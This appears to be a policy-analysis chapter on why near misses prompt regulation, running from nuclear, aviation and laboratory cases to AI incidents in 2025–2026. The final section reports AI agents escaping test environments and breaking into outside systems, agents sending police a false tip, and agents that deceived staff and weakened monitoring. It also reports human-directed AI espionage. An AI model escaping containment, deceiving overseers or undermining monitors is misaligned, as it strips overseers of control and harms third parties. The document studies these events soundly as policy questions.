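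*Perception of Risk* (Slovic, 1987) described which hazards have high signal value. Slovic and his colleagues had asked people to rate 81 hazards on questions such as how new the hazard was, how well science understood it and whether people exposed to it could control it. Many of the ratings rose and fell together, so the researchers could summarise them in two dimensions, dread and unfamiliarity. People dread a hazard if they see it as uncontrollable, potentially catastrophic and unfair in whom it harms. They find it unfamiliar if it is new, if they cannot observe it or if the harm appears much later. Nuclear power scored high on both. The more people dreaded a hazard, the more strictly they wanted the government to regulate it, whereas experts' ratings of risk mostly followed expected annual deaths.

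Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) point out in *The Social Amplification of Risk* that a train wreck can kill many people and cause little wider disturbance, because people think they understand trains. But a small accident at a nuclear reactor or a genetics laboratory can cause great concern if people conclude that the managers do not understand or control the hazard. The article lists five kinds of event with potentially high signal value, and none is a fatal accident. One is an official's resignation on grounds of conscience. Another is a regulator's assurance that a contaminant in the water supply poses very little risk compared with other things, which residents may take to mean the regulator does not care about them.

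Signal value helps explain why nuclear accidents alarm people more than their death tolls would suggest. It also agrees with the earlier calculation in which one accident raised the estimated risk of a poorly known technology nearly ninefold. But it doesn't explain why Three Mile Island had more effect on policy than the stuck valve at Davis-Besse in 1977, since both involved the same hazard and the public would have dreaded them equally. The theory also gives no reason to expect near-collisions between airliners, a very familiar hazard, to influence the aviation law of 2024.

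### How news of a danger grows or shrinks

The public never heard about the 1977 event, so it could not dread it. Kasperson and colleagues built their framework, the social amplification of risk, around how information travels. They borrowed the idea of amplification from communications theory, in which each transmitter strengthens some parts of a message, weakens or drops others, and passes it on. In their framework, amplification has two stages, the transfer of information and society's response to it.

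In the transfer stage, information passes through "stations", which include the scientists who assess the risk, the agencies that manage it, journalists, campaign groups, and networks of friends and colleagues. People at each station take in only part of the information. They interpret it, attach values to it and compare their interpretation with their peers' before deciding whether to tolerate the risk or act on it. A signal is likely to grow if there is a lot of information, people dispute the facts, the story is dramatic, or it brings to mind powerful symbols such as mushroom clouds. Three Mile Island had all four. The most dramatic report was that the hydrogen bubble might explode within two days and blow the head off the reactor. Kasperson and colleagues doubt that balanced coverage would have calmed people, because frightening claims tend to outweigh reassuring ones.

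In the response stage, people use mental shortcuts, political groups adopt the issue, and some places or technologies acquire a stigma. The effects can then spread far beyond the original event. When Switzerland destroyed 200 tons of contaminated Vacherin cheese, French producers at first celebrated, but worldwide sales of the cheese from all producers fell by more than 25 per cent. A strong response also does not always improve safety. After Three Mile Island, operators around the world shut down and restarted reactors more often for safety checks, although those are the riskiest phases of operation.

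The same process can also make a danger seem smaller, as it does with smoking and with radon gas in houses. The 1977 incident at Davis-Besse fits this pattern well. The plant, the manufacturer and the NRC each passed on less than they knew, and almost nothing reached journalists or campaigners.

The framework can fit any outcome, because the stations can be said to have amplified the signal if rules followed and weakened it if nothing did. In 1988 its creators left open whether a theory built on it would ever predict how the public would respond. HSE (2001), a report from Britain's workplace safety regulator, describes an attempt to derive testable hypotheses about what triggers amplification. The researchers concluded that the framework needed new concepts before it could have any predictive power.

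Kasperson, Webler and colleagues (2022), in *The social amplification of risk framework*, accepted that the framework was "not a predictive theory of social outcomes". They defended it as a way to organise evidence and suggest hypotheses, which is reasonable but a much smaller claim. One study they introduce applied the framework to the American opioid crisis. It helped the researchers to organise the history, in which a muted response before 2011 gave way to alarm, but not to judge whether either response was appropriate.

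The anthropologist Steve Rayner raised a different objection, that the framework treats the experts' estimate as correct and everyone else's as a distortion. The 1988 article denies that there is any "true" risk, but many of its examples are risks that worried the public and that experts considered minor. The objection matters for near misses because experts can misjudge how close an event came to disaster. In 1979 the official account of Three Mile Island did not include the fact that part of the core had melted, so in that respect the public's alarm was more justified than it seemed.

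The four attributes of information are the most useful part because a researcher could measure them before knowing how regulators would respond. But according to the 2022 article, nobody had examined them in depth until a study of offshore wind power in the same journal issue.

### Harm that people can see

Kasperson and colleagues expect disputes among experts to increase alarm, because people conclude that nobody really understands the hazard. In Birkland's account of Three Mile Island, by contrast, the dispute over harm let each side keep the view it already held.

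These explanations may apply to different people. Disagreement among experts can frighten people who live near a plant while giving legislators a respectable reason to wait. The aftermath of Three Mile Island is consistent with this. Many residents left and public support for nuclear power fell, but Congress enacted little.

Harm can be visible even when no one dies. Outsiders could see or feel it at Institute, Richmond and Garden Grove, and a binding rule or statute followed each event.

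Harm that the public can see matters less when specialists make the decision, because damage has to be visible to whoever can make the rule. The NRC's engineers could understand the hole in the Davis-Besse reactor lid without public alarm. Legislators mostly depend on what their constituents can see.

### Earthquakes, hurricanes and organised advocates

Earthquakes and hurricanes both do great visible harm, so Birkland could compare them to see what else affects policy. He found in *After Disaster* that major earthquakes led Congress to discuss how to reduce the damage from future ones, whereas after major hurricanes it talked mostly about relief for victims.

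He attributed the difference to the policy communities. Seismologists and engineers had been organising around earthquakes for years, and in 1977 Congress created the National Earthquake Hazards Reduction Program. That gave them a law to defend and improve, and regular hearings where they could do so. When an earthquake struck, they could testify about building standards and research. Meteorologists studied hurricanes, but no comparable group was pressing Congress for stronger buildings or less construction on exposed coasts. Witnesses at hearings after a hurricane tended to be officials from the damaged area seeking money.

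Advocates of earthquake safety could sometimes use a warning that did no harm. In 1976 government scientists reported that the ground around Palmdale, north of Los Angeles, had risen, and some feared a large earthquake was coming. Surveyors later questioned how much of the rise was real, but it had already drawn attention to the earthquake bill.

The comparison has weaknesses. California has much of the country's earthquake risk and a large delegation in Congress, while hurricanes give days of warning, so forecasting and evacuation can seem to be enough. A study of Congress also misses state action, such as the stronger statewide building code that Florida adopted after Hurricane Andrew in 1992. Because both hazards kill people, the comparison shows what advocates can do with attention they already have, but it is weaker evidence on whether an event without deaths can get attention.

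Advocates probably matter even more after a near miss, because somebody has to explain the disaster that could have happened. After the 1977 near miss at Davis-Besse, the people able to explain this were engineers and officials who wrote to their own organisations and whose jobs did not include campaigning.

### Power to act without a new law

A regulator that already has the legal power to act does not need a majority in the legislature. This helps explain why the NRC moved faster than Congress after Three Mile Island, and why the FAA did so after the 2025 collision.

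But the FAA had held the same power throughout more than a decade of close passes, and the NRC could have written to every plant in 1977. Legal power therefore explains the speed or form of an institution's response better than whether it responded. A regulator may also be reluctant to use its power if that would mean admitting its own mistake. The FAA, for example, was responsible for the helicopter route.

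Rules made this way are also easier to undo. The EPA has repeatedly rewritten its accident-prevention rule, but the disclosure law Congress passed in 1986 is still in force.

### Scoring the cases

The table scores fourteen events on these explanations. Advocates and remedies have separate columns because some events had only one. Each entry is a judgement made under the following rules.

- "Dreaded, unfamiliar" depends on the type of hazard, whatever the public's reaction to the event. Otherwise the score would partly depend on the outcome it is meant to explain.
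- "In the news" means that national news organisations reported the danger itself within days.
- "Visible harm" means that outsiders could see or feel damage, illness or an evacuation.
- "Advocates" means an organised group, outside the regulator and the company, that pressed for change.
- "Remedy" means that somebody already had a specific, workable fix.
- "Power" means that a regulator could impose that kind of fix without a new statute.
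- "Binding rule" means a rule, order or statute that dealt with the hazard within six years, before it killed anyone in that setting.

| Event | Dreaded, unfamiliar | In the news | Visible harm | Advocates | Remedy | Power | Binding rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browns Ferry fire, 1975 | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Davis-Besse valve, 1977 | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
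| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Davis-Besse corrosion, 2002 | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Near miss at Dulles, 1974 | No | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reagan National before the 2025 collision | No | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Runway near-collisions, 2023 | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Institute leak, 1985 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
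| Richmond fire, 2012 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Torrance explosion, 2015 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Philadelphia fire, 2019 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Garden Grove, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| LTCM, 1998 | No | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| Gilt crisis, 2022 | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Nine of the events led to a binding rule and five did not. A feature that helps explain the outcomes should be more common among the nine.

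| Feature | Events with a binding rule (9) | Events without one (5) |
|---|---|---|
| Organised advocates | 8 | 1 |
| In the national news | 7 | 1 |
| Dreaded, unfamiliar hazard | 6 | 2 |
| Visible harm | 5 | 1 |
| Remedy ready | 7 | 4 |
| Regulator with power | 7 | 4 |

The presence of advocates and national news coverage best distinguish the events that led to a binding rule from those that didn't. All six events with both led to a rule, and none of the three with neither did. Of the five with only one, three led to rules (the Browns Ferry fire, the corrosion at Davis-Besse and the gilt crisis) and two did not (Torrance and LTCM).

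A ready remedy and a regulator with the power to act were both present in about four-fifths of the events, whether or not policy changed, so neither distinguishes the events that led to change from those that did not. They may still be necessary for some kinds of change, but in most of these industries somebody already knew what to do and had the authority to do it. The usual obstacle was a lack of outside pressure.

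Visible harm seems to make new rules more likely, but it does not seem essential. Rules followed five of the six events with visible harm and four of the eight without it. A dreaded, unfamiliar hazard makes less difference, though the table may understate its effect, because campaigners can more easily recruit people who are already afraid.

The table leaves out opposition, which was strong at Torrance and after the rescue of LTCM. Moving the helicopters at Reagan National would also have inconvenienced several powerful users of the airspace. At Davis-Besse in 1977 and Dulles in 1974, there was hardly any expense for anyone to oppose, and the warnings failed because too few people received them. A near miss can therefore fail to change policy either because the news doesn't reach anyone who would press for change, or because those people lose to those who would bear the burden. Strong opposition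 does not always prevent change. The nuclear industry, for example, accepted expensive requirements after Three Mile Island.

Some answers in the last column overstate the event's effect on policy. Bhopal contributed more than the Institute leak did to the 1986 law. The runway near-collisions influenced a law that Congress had to pass in some form anyway. After the gilt crisis, Ireland and Luxembourg set the binding limit, while the British regulator issued guidance. The answer for Torrance may understate the explosion's effect, because the federal rule of 2024, nine years later, also covers its refinery.

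### How easily the scores could change

With so few cases, scoring one or two differently can change the result. If advocates made no difference, a split at least as uneven as eight of nine against one of five would occur by chance about 2 per cent of the time. But a reader could reasonably disagree with two of those scores. Several organisations had complained to the FAA about unclear approach clearances before the Dulles near miss, and a group of controllers campaigned inside the FAA to move the helicopter route. If both count as advocates, the split becomes eight of nine against three of five, and the probability rises to about 27 per cent.

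Advocates and news coverage are also hard to separate from each other and from the event. Journalists look for campaigners to quote, and campaigners organise around what is in the news. Residents formed the Torrance Refinery Action Alliance after the explosion there, so the event produced the advocates. The scores cannot show whether the advocates or the event came first in the other cases.

Nine of the fourteen events led to binding rules, but that share is not an estimate of how often near misses lead to regulation, because most near misses are never written about. Including the missing events would probably strengthen the link between publicity and rules, though some may have led to little-publicized rule changes that historians also didn't record.

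Finally, anyone who fills in such a table already knows the outcomes, and so may find organised advocates where a rule passed and overlook them where it did not. It would be fairer to have several people who do not know the cases score the events from descriptions that omit the outcomes. Scoring events that were not used to build the list is a partial substitute.

### Laboratories in 2014

In June 2014 workers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) failed to kill anthrax samples properly before sending them to laboratories not equipped for live anthrax. Dozens of staff may have been exposed. On 1 July a government scientist found forgotten vials of smallpox from the 1950s in a storage room on the National Institutes of Health campus in Maryland. Later that month the CDC disclosed that another of its laboratories had sent the Department of Agriculture a mild strain of bird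 flu that it had contaminated with the far more dangerous H5N1 strain. No one fell ill in any of the three incidents.

The lapses had all six features except visible harm. People dread these diseases, national news organisations covered each lapse, and the government controlled both its own laboratories and its research grants. There were also organised advocates. In July the Cambridge Working Group, a group of scientists, cited the lapses and called for limits on experiments that make dangerous viruses easier to spread. Critics had been pressing for such limits since 2011, when two research teams reported that they had altered H5N1 so that it spread between ferrets. Researchers had already paused the work voluntarily for about a year.

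The government responded, as one would expect from the list. On 17 October 2014 the White House announced a pause in new federal funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous to mammals or more easily spread through the air. It asked scientists already doing such work to stop voluntarily. The pause lasted until December 2017, when the government replaced it with a procedure for reviewing proposals.

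The list would not have predicted which problem the response addressed. The lapses were mistakes in storing, killing and shipping microbes, and none of them came from the experiments that the government stopped funding. The CDC closed the laboratories involved and tightened its own procedures, but the policy that lasted longest dealt with a related problem that people had already criticised and that already had a proposed solution. Kingdon's theory explains this better than theories of risk perception do.

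The pause was also a weak form of binding rule. It applied only to people who wanted federal money, and the government could impose it without anyone's permission. Congress held hearings on the lapses but passed no general law on laboratory safety in response.

### An asteroid and a comet

In March 1989 an asteroid a few hundred metres across passed within about 700,000 kilometres of Earth, less than twice the distance to the Moon. Astronomers discovered it only after it had gone by. Newspapers reported the close call, and Congress asked NASA to study how to find such objects. In 1992 a NASA workshop proposed a network of new telescopes, but Congress did not fund it.

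In July 1994 fragments of the comet Shoemaker–Levy 9 struck Jupiter. Astronomers had predicted the date, so they were watching through telescopes around the world, and amateurs could see the dark marks the impacts left. That summer a House committee asked NASA for a plan to catalogue near-Earth asteroids and comets more than a kilometre across. In 1998 NASA adopted the goal of finding 90 per cent of them within ten years.

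| Feature | Asteroid, 1989 | Comet, 1994 |
|---|---|---|
| Dreaded, unfamiliar hazard | Yes | Yes |
| In the national news | Yes | Yes |
| Visible harm | No | Yes, on Jupiter |
| Organised advocates | A few astronomers | Yes |
| Remedy ready | No | Yes |
| Power to act | Yes, with funding | Yes, with funding |
| Response | A study | A search programme, four years later |

These two events are useful to compare because they involved the same hazard and institutions. The 1989 asteroid narrowly missed Earth and the comet never threatened it, but the larger response followed the comet. This may be because the comet did visible harm, which showed that large impacts still happen. It may also be because a remedy was ready. Having one made no difference in the main table, but here NASA had no plan in 1989 and had one by 1994, partly because the asteroid had led to the study. An event that produces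 only a report can make it easier to act after the next one.

In March 1998 astronomers announced that an asteroid might come very close to Earth in 2028, but within about a day they had ruled out an impact. Two Hollywood films about impacts opened within months. Nobody can separate the effects of these events on policy from the comet's.

The search programme was also easier to obtain than a regulation. It cost a few million dollars a year, gave astronomers work they wanted, and placed no duty on any company. Few people opposed it, so the asteroid and the comet do not show whether a warning can overcome opposition from people who would have to pay for the remedy.

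### The Cuban missile crisis

For thirteen days in October 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. A Soviet-supplied missile killed an American pilot, Rudolf Anderson, over the island, but nuclear war did not break out.

Slow communication had made the Cuban missile crisis more dangerous. Messages between the two leaders took hours to send, decode and translate, and on the last day the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had his reply read out on the radio to save time. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up the "hotline", a direct teleprinter link between Moscow and Washington. In August they and Britain signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

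The Cuban missile crisis caused dread and drew news coverage, and advocates and remedies already existed. People had proposed a direct link between Washington and Moscow years earlier. Negotiators had been discussing a test ban since 1958, and groups of scientists and mothers had campaigned against the radioactive fallout from nuclear tests. The talks had stalled over how to verify that nobody was testing underground, so the governments left underground tests out of the ban.

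The hotline is better evidence for the effect of the near miss, because it dealt with a fault that the crisis had exposed. The test ban dealt mainly with fallout, which had been harming people for years, and it would have done little to prevent another confrontation. The crisis contributed to the ban by making both leaders more willing to reach an agreement. Even so, the United States carried out most of its nuclear tests after signing the ban, testing underground.

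The need for Senate approval affected the order of events. The two governments could set up the hotline without it, but President Kennedy needed two-thirds of the senators to approve the treaty, which they did by 80 votes to 19 in September 1963.

Some action followed each of these test cases, so they cannot show how often the list would wrongly predict a response. A Soviet false alarm is a partial check. On 26 September 1983, an early-warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report false. The public did not learn of this until the 1990s, so nobody could campaign about it, and it led to no agreement between the two countries. The Soviet military may have corrected the system privately.

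The secrecy of the 1983 alarm fits the list, but whether the people in power experienced the danger themselves may matter as much. In 1962, Kennedy and Khrushchev had been through the near miss and could act on what they had learned. In the other cases, the people who could change the rules had mostly heard about the danger from somebody else.

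## What have governments done about AI incidents that killed nobody?

Officials learned about most AI incidents in 2025 and 2026 from others, usually the company whose system had caused them. In the best-known incident, in July 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little human direction) run by OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, escaped from a test and broke into another company's systems. Nobody was hurt. By 4 December 2026, legislators had written letters, introduced bills and held a hearing, federal agencies had published guidance, and six technology companies had signed an accord at the White House, but Congress had not passed a law in response.

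### Earlier incidents

On 13 November 2025 the AI company Anthropic announced that hackers had used its Claude model to try to break into about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. According to its report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the hackers got into a small number of these organisations, and Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. Anthropic was highly confident that the Chinese state had sponsored the hackers.

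Leaders of a House committee wrote to Anthropic two weeks later to request testimony. The hearing, on 17 December, also covered quantum computing and cloud services, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025). The committee's chairman, Andrew Garbarino, concluded that the United States should use more AI in its cyber defences. Meanwhile, federal policy was moving away from AI regulation. On 11 December President Donald Trump signed an order telling federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they considered onerous, according to *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026).

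Attackers did more measurable harm in Mexico. Between December 2025 and mid-February 2026, they used Claude and an OpenAI model to break into nine government agencies, according to Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government*. Gambit Security, the Israeli firm that reported the attack, counted 195 million stolen identities and tax records. Mexico has about 130 million people, so the count probably includes companies, duplicates or people who have died.

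No Mexican agency confirmed Gambit's account. The Los Angeles Times' *Hacker used Anthropic's Claude AI to steal Mexican government data* (2026) reports that the tax authority found no evidence of a breach in its logs, that the electoral institute had identified no unauthorised access, and that the state of Jalisco said only federal networks were affected. The attackers also reached a water utility, where Claude identified the systems that run the physical equipment as a target, though the attackers had not planned this. The attempt to breach them failed, and the utility said it had detected no intrusion. Thefts of this kind have continued, and The Hacker News' *CyberXero Uses Claude Code in Campaign That Stole Over 628,000 Ukrainian Records* (2026) describes one from October.

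In April 2026 Anthropic published a system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a document describing the new model's abilities and test results. The card disclosed that the model had got out of a closed test environment and posted on public web pages without being told to. *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, an August newsletter article from Digital Spirits, points out that this disclosure was deep in a 244-page document.

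Officials responded to Mythos mainly because it was so good at finding security flaws. In May, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the Commerce Department access to unreleased models (Lau and Frame, *May 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). The White House considered requiring government clearance before release, which one adviser compared to the approval of new drugs, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*. The administration then postponed a weaker order for a voluntary review, and Trump signed a voluntary version in June.

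The government also imposed export controls that month that forced Anthropic to withdraw public access to its newest models, according to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026). It lifted the controls around the end of the month. The administration had therefore already legally restricted one developer before anyone knew of the July breach.

### The breach of Hugging Face

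OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack when hundreds of its agents left the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and code. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards for the test. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI said on 21 July that it was. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agents also broke into a customer's account at Modal, another technology firm.

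Other companies then made similar disclosures.

- On 30 July Anthropic said that its models had hacked three companies during security tests, because a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the tests connected to the internet. It disclosed a fourth case in September.
- On 6 August Meta disclosed a case of its own.
- In September Google and OpenAI reported further cases of models probing or entering outside systems without permission. OpenAI's included American and Australian government websites.
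- On 9 October Anthropic said that its agents had tried to apply for visas on a State Department website, sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide, and avoided a fee for public data on a state website.

Two earlier incidents also came to light after July, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. One, in May, involved RubyGems, a library of shared software, and the other was a June breach of an Australian government health portal. The Hugging Face breach was therefore the first of its kind that the public heard about in time to react, though others had happened before it.

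The known harm from these cases was unauthorised access, some wasted official time and the work of investigating. The companies have reported no deaths or injuries. The July breach was less damaging than the theft in Mexico but had much higher signal value, because it suggested that developers could not reliably contain their own systems.

### What officials did next

The table places the main American responses on the ladder from attention to statute. The last column is a judgement based mostly on dates.

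| Rung | Response | Date in 2026 | Did the incidents prompt it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | AI Kill Switch Act introduced | 23 July | Partly |
| Attention | Letters to OpenAI from a House subcommittee's leaders and 15 state attorneys general | 3 August | Yes |
| Attention | Senate hearing on "rogue AI" | 30 September | Yes |
| Inquiry | Senator Josh Hawley's investigation of OpenAI | 10 September | Yes |
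| Inquiry | Federal Trade Commission subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic | 15 October | Partly; the inquiry began earlier |
| Inquiry | White House task force to assess AI risks | October | Partly |
| Voluntary commitment | White House accord | 29 September | Partly |
| Agency guidance | Ten practices for handling incidents in training and tests | 16 October | Probably |
| Binding agency rule | None | | |
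| Statute | None from Congress; two California laws on evaluators and auditors | 9 September | No; legislators introduced them in 2025 |

In separate letters on 3 August, the House subcommittee's leaders asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for a briefing, and fifteen Republican attorneys general demanded that the company keep all its data about the breach. The attorneys general cited reports of warning signs inside OpenAI before July. On 29 September the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed employees' concerns about weak oversight of tests to keep to the release schedule. If the reports are accurate, OpenAI resembles Babcock and Wilcox, which one of its own engineers had warned more than a year before the Three Mile Island accident.

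Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened his investigation on 10 September. The same day Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, asked OpenAI to let federal cybersecurity agencies assess its models. OpenAI replied that it had already investigated the breach extensively and published a detailed report, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach* (2026).

Hawley also chaired the hearing on 30 September. Chris Painter, president of METR, a non-profit that works with AI companies to study their models, asked companies and the government to publish more about incidents and how well safeguards work. Several senators supported him. Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*, reports that the hearing closed without agreement on what to do next. Hawley wanted to make developers liable for recklessly designing agents and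 users liable for recklessly deploying them. Both could also face criminal charges, according to the trade publication MeriTalk.

The trade commission's inquiry is stronger than a hearing because companies must answer a subpoena. It concerns possible violations of existing consumer protection law, and in October the commission demanded documents on recent incidents, safeguards and marketing. *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by the end of the month the commission also wanted Anthropic's executives to testify. Axios reported that the inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed the breach, so the incidents probably widened the inquiry rather than caused it.

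No president appointed an independent commission like the one Carter appointed after Three Mile Island. The nearest equivalent is the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that Trump announced in early October under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Its members are administration officials, and it covers AI's risks and opportunities in general rather than what went wrong in July.

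The 16 October guidance dealt most directly with July's problem. Three federal bodies, including the National Security Agency, advised developers to limit what agents can reach during tests and to keep monitoring systems out of the agents' control. Developers may ignore this advice without penalty. Four days after the guidance, OpenAI reported that agents working on its internal code had deceived staff and weakened its monitoring.

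### The kill switch bill

Two days after OpenAI took responsibility for the breach, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, proposed the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require developers to keep the ability to slow down or shut off their most powerful systems. After consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence officials, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown of a system judged capable of catastrophic harm. Stan (2026), in *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models*, notes a drawback for Trump's opponents: his administration would decide when to use the power.

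The bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. Companies would have to report incidents within 15 days. Penalties would reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

These rules might not have applied to the July breach. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill counts only incidents outside structured testing and only systems that a company offers to others. The breach began in a test, and one of the models was an unreleased prototype. The sponsors had probably written much of the bill before they knew what had happened, because two days is little time to draft it and a bill written in response to the breach would probably have covered tests.

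As written, the bill would give officials power over a released system that escapes control, but it might not require companies to report the kind of near miss that would warn those officials. It therefore resembles the response to the laboratory accidents of 2014, when the government stopped funding a kind of experiment that had not caused them. Lieu and Moran could fix the gap with a short amendment.

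Existing reporting duties have gaps too. The Institute for Law & AI argues that the European Union's AI Act, which requires developers to report serious incidents, would cover events like the July breach only if regulators interpret it in light of its purpose. The institute also doubts that American state laws are well suited to such events.

### Laws that were already on the way

Several laws and proposals that appeared soon after the breach were already under way before it. California adopted a law on the safety of the most advanced models in September 2025, and New York followed in December. Illinois's governor signed a similar law on 6 July 2026, ten days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, so none of the three can have been a response to it.

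The two California laws of 9 September 2026 set up systems for certifying independent AI evaluators and registering auditors. They would have been useful after July, but legislators had introduced both in early 2025. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) also lists dozens of other technology bills that Governor Gavin Newsom signed that month. These concerned children's safety, data centres and decisions about employees, so counting them as responses to the breach would greatly exaggerate its effect.

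The leading federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced on the same day as the kill switch bill. It would require developers to publish information about their models, plan for severe risks, report incidents and accept outside reviews. The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that a draft came out on 4 June, so the breach drew attention to a proposal that already existed. Senator Mark Warner's bill on testing and voluntary incident reports came out on the day of OpenAI's announcement, so he must have started work on it earlier.

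The breach more clearly prompted the Stop Rogue AI Act, which two members of the House announced on 9 September. They cited the Hugging Face breach as an example of a cyberattack by agents that nobody noticed in time. The bill is a much milder remedy than a shutdown power. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), it would ask the government's standards agency to write guidelines for tracking and controlling agents.

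Governments abroad also acted in September. *Global Digital Policy Roundup* (Buza and Yönt Gökcen, 2026) lists three actions: twenty governments and the European Union adopted *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, Italy issued a decree on liability under the EU's AI Act, and China published version 3.0 of its AI safety framework. The summer's events may have contributed to the joint call, but Italy was implementing a law the EU had passed in 2024, and China was revising an existing framework.

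### The accord and the case for it

On 29 September the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed an accord with Trump. The companies promised internal controls, oversight teams, independent auditors and an independent committee to review the findings. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no law requires the companies to follow it.

In its legislative framework of March 2026, months before the breach, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" instead of fifty different state standards. It argued that states should not regulate AI development, because the work crosses state borders and affects foreign policy and national security, according to National Law Review's *The Politics of AI Regulation* (2026). The administration also preferred to rely on existing agencies and focus on demonstrable harms. Republican senators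 at the September hearing added that the United States must not fall behind China.

After Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on 12 September for companies to slow down, Trump asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. He also called the claim that AI would destroy the world a "hoax".

Senator Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, made a better argument for waiting. On 16 September he blocked Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, who was trying to skip a full debate and pass his own bill requiring a kill switch. Paul warned that an open-ended requirement could reach search engines and medical software, and proposed a committee to study the risks first, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). The gap in Lieu and Moran's bill gives this argument some support,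 because a rule written in a hurry can easily miss the event that prompted it.

Kennedy replied that another study would only cause more delay. At the hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, said that companies could simply stop being morally bound. Senator Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, argued that voluntary measures would not protect power grids, hospitals and other essential services.

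The two sides disagree mainly about what should count as evidence. A government that waits for demonstrable harm will hardly ever act on a near miss. The administration would reply that rules based on imagined harm also have costs, and that companies have strong reasons to prevent embarrassing break-ins. Some evidence supports the second point. Without an order from any regulator, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models on 25 September and said three days later that it would not release its newest one because of safety concerns.

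But the companies can reverse those decisions whenever they like, and each loses business by being more careful than its rivals. Agreeing to be careful together carries legal risk, since four paying users of AI products have sued several developers, claiming that a coordinated slowdown breaks competition law. Hawley opposes exempting the companies from that law, so he would leave safety to the courts and prosecutors. After Three Mile Island, the nuclear industry policed itself with some success, but it did so under a regulator that could close a plant, and the accord has no such regulator.

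Anthropic drafted a bill that would require outside evaluators to report imminent risks within 72 hours and let the Commerce Department ask a court to block a model. The department could do so only if the model created a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of $1 billion in damage, from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or an escape from its developer's control. To block a model after a break-in like July's, officials would have to show that the next one was likely to be far worse. Safety campaigners said the draft was weaker than the FRONTIER Act, and Anthropic said it would reconsider the thresholds.

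### Why July was different

The July breach caused great surprise, although earlier incidents had already shown that models could escape, hack and do harm. Digital Spirits suggests this was because the breach made a good story, much like science fiction, and because the developers themselves told people it mattered. Nobody with comparable authority had drawn attention to the Mexican case, and Anthropic had reported the Mythos escape in a document few people read.

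The first campaign is evidence against the second explanation. Anthropic announced it prominently in November 2025 and it made the front pages, but it led to little more than a shared hearing. The table compares the four incidents on two other features.

| Incident | Who announced it | Human attacker | Victim that confirmed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | Anthropic | Yes | None named |
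| Mexican agencies, 2025–26 | A security firm | Yes | None; several denied it |
| Mythos escape, April 2026 | Anthropic, in a long document | No | None |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | No | Hugging Face |

If a person directed the attack, officials can blame the attacker and respond with police work, sanctions or better defences, roughly as the House committee did in 2025. They are more likely to blame the company that built the system if nobody directed the attack. Hawley's comparison with faulty products depends on this.

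An event is harder to dismiss when the victim speaks publicly about it. Hugging Face reported the break-in before OpenAI did and later published its own timeline, so OpenAI could not have kept it secret. In Mexico, the supposed victims disputed the theft, and the country's legislators do not regulate the American companies that made the tools. From September, government websites were among the targets, which gave officials a more direct interest.

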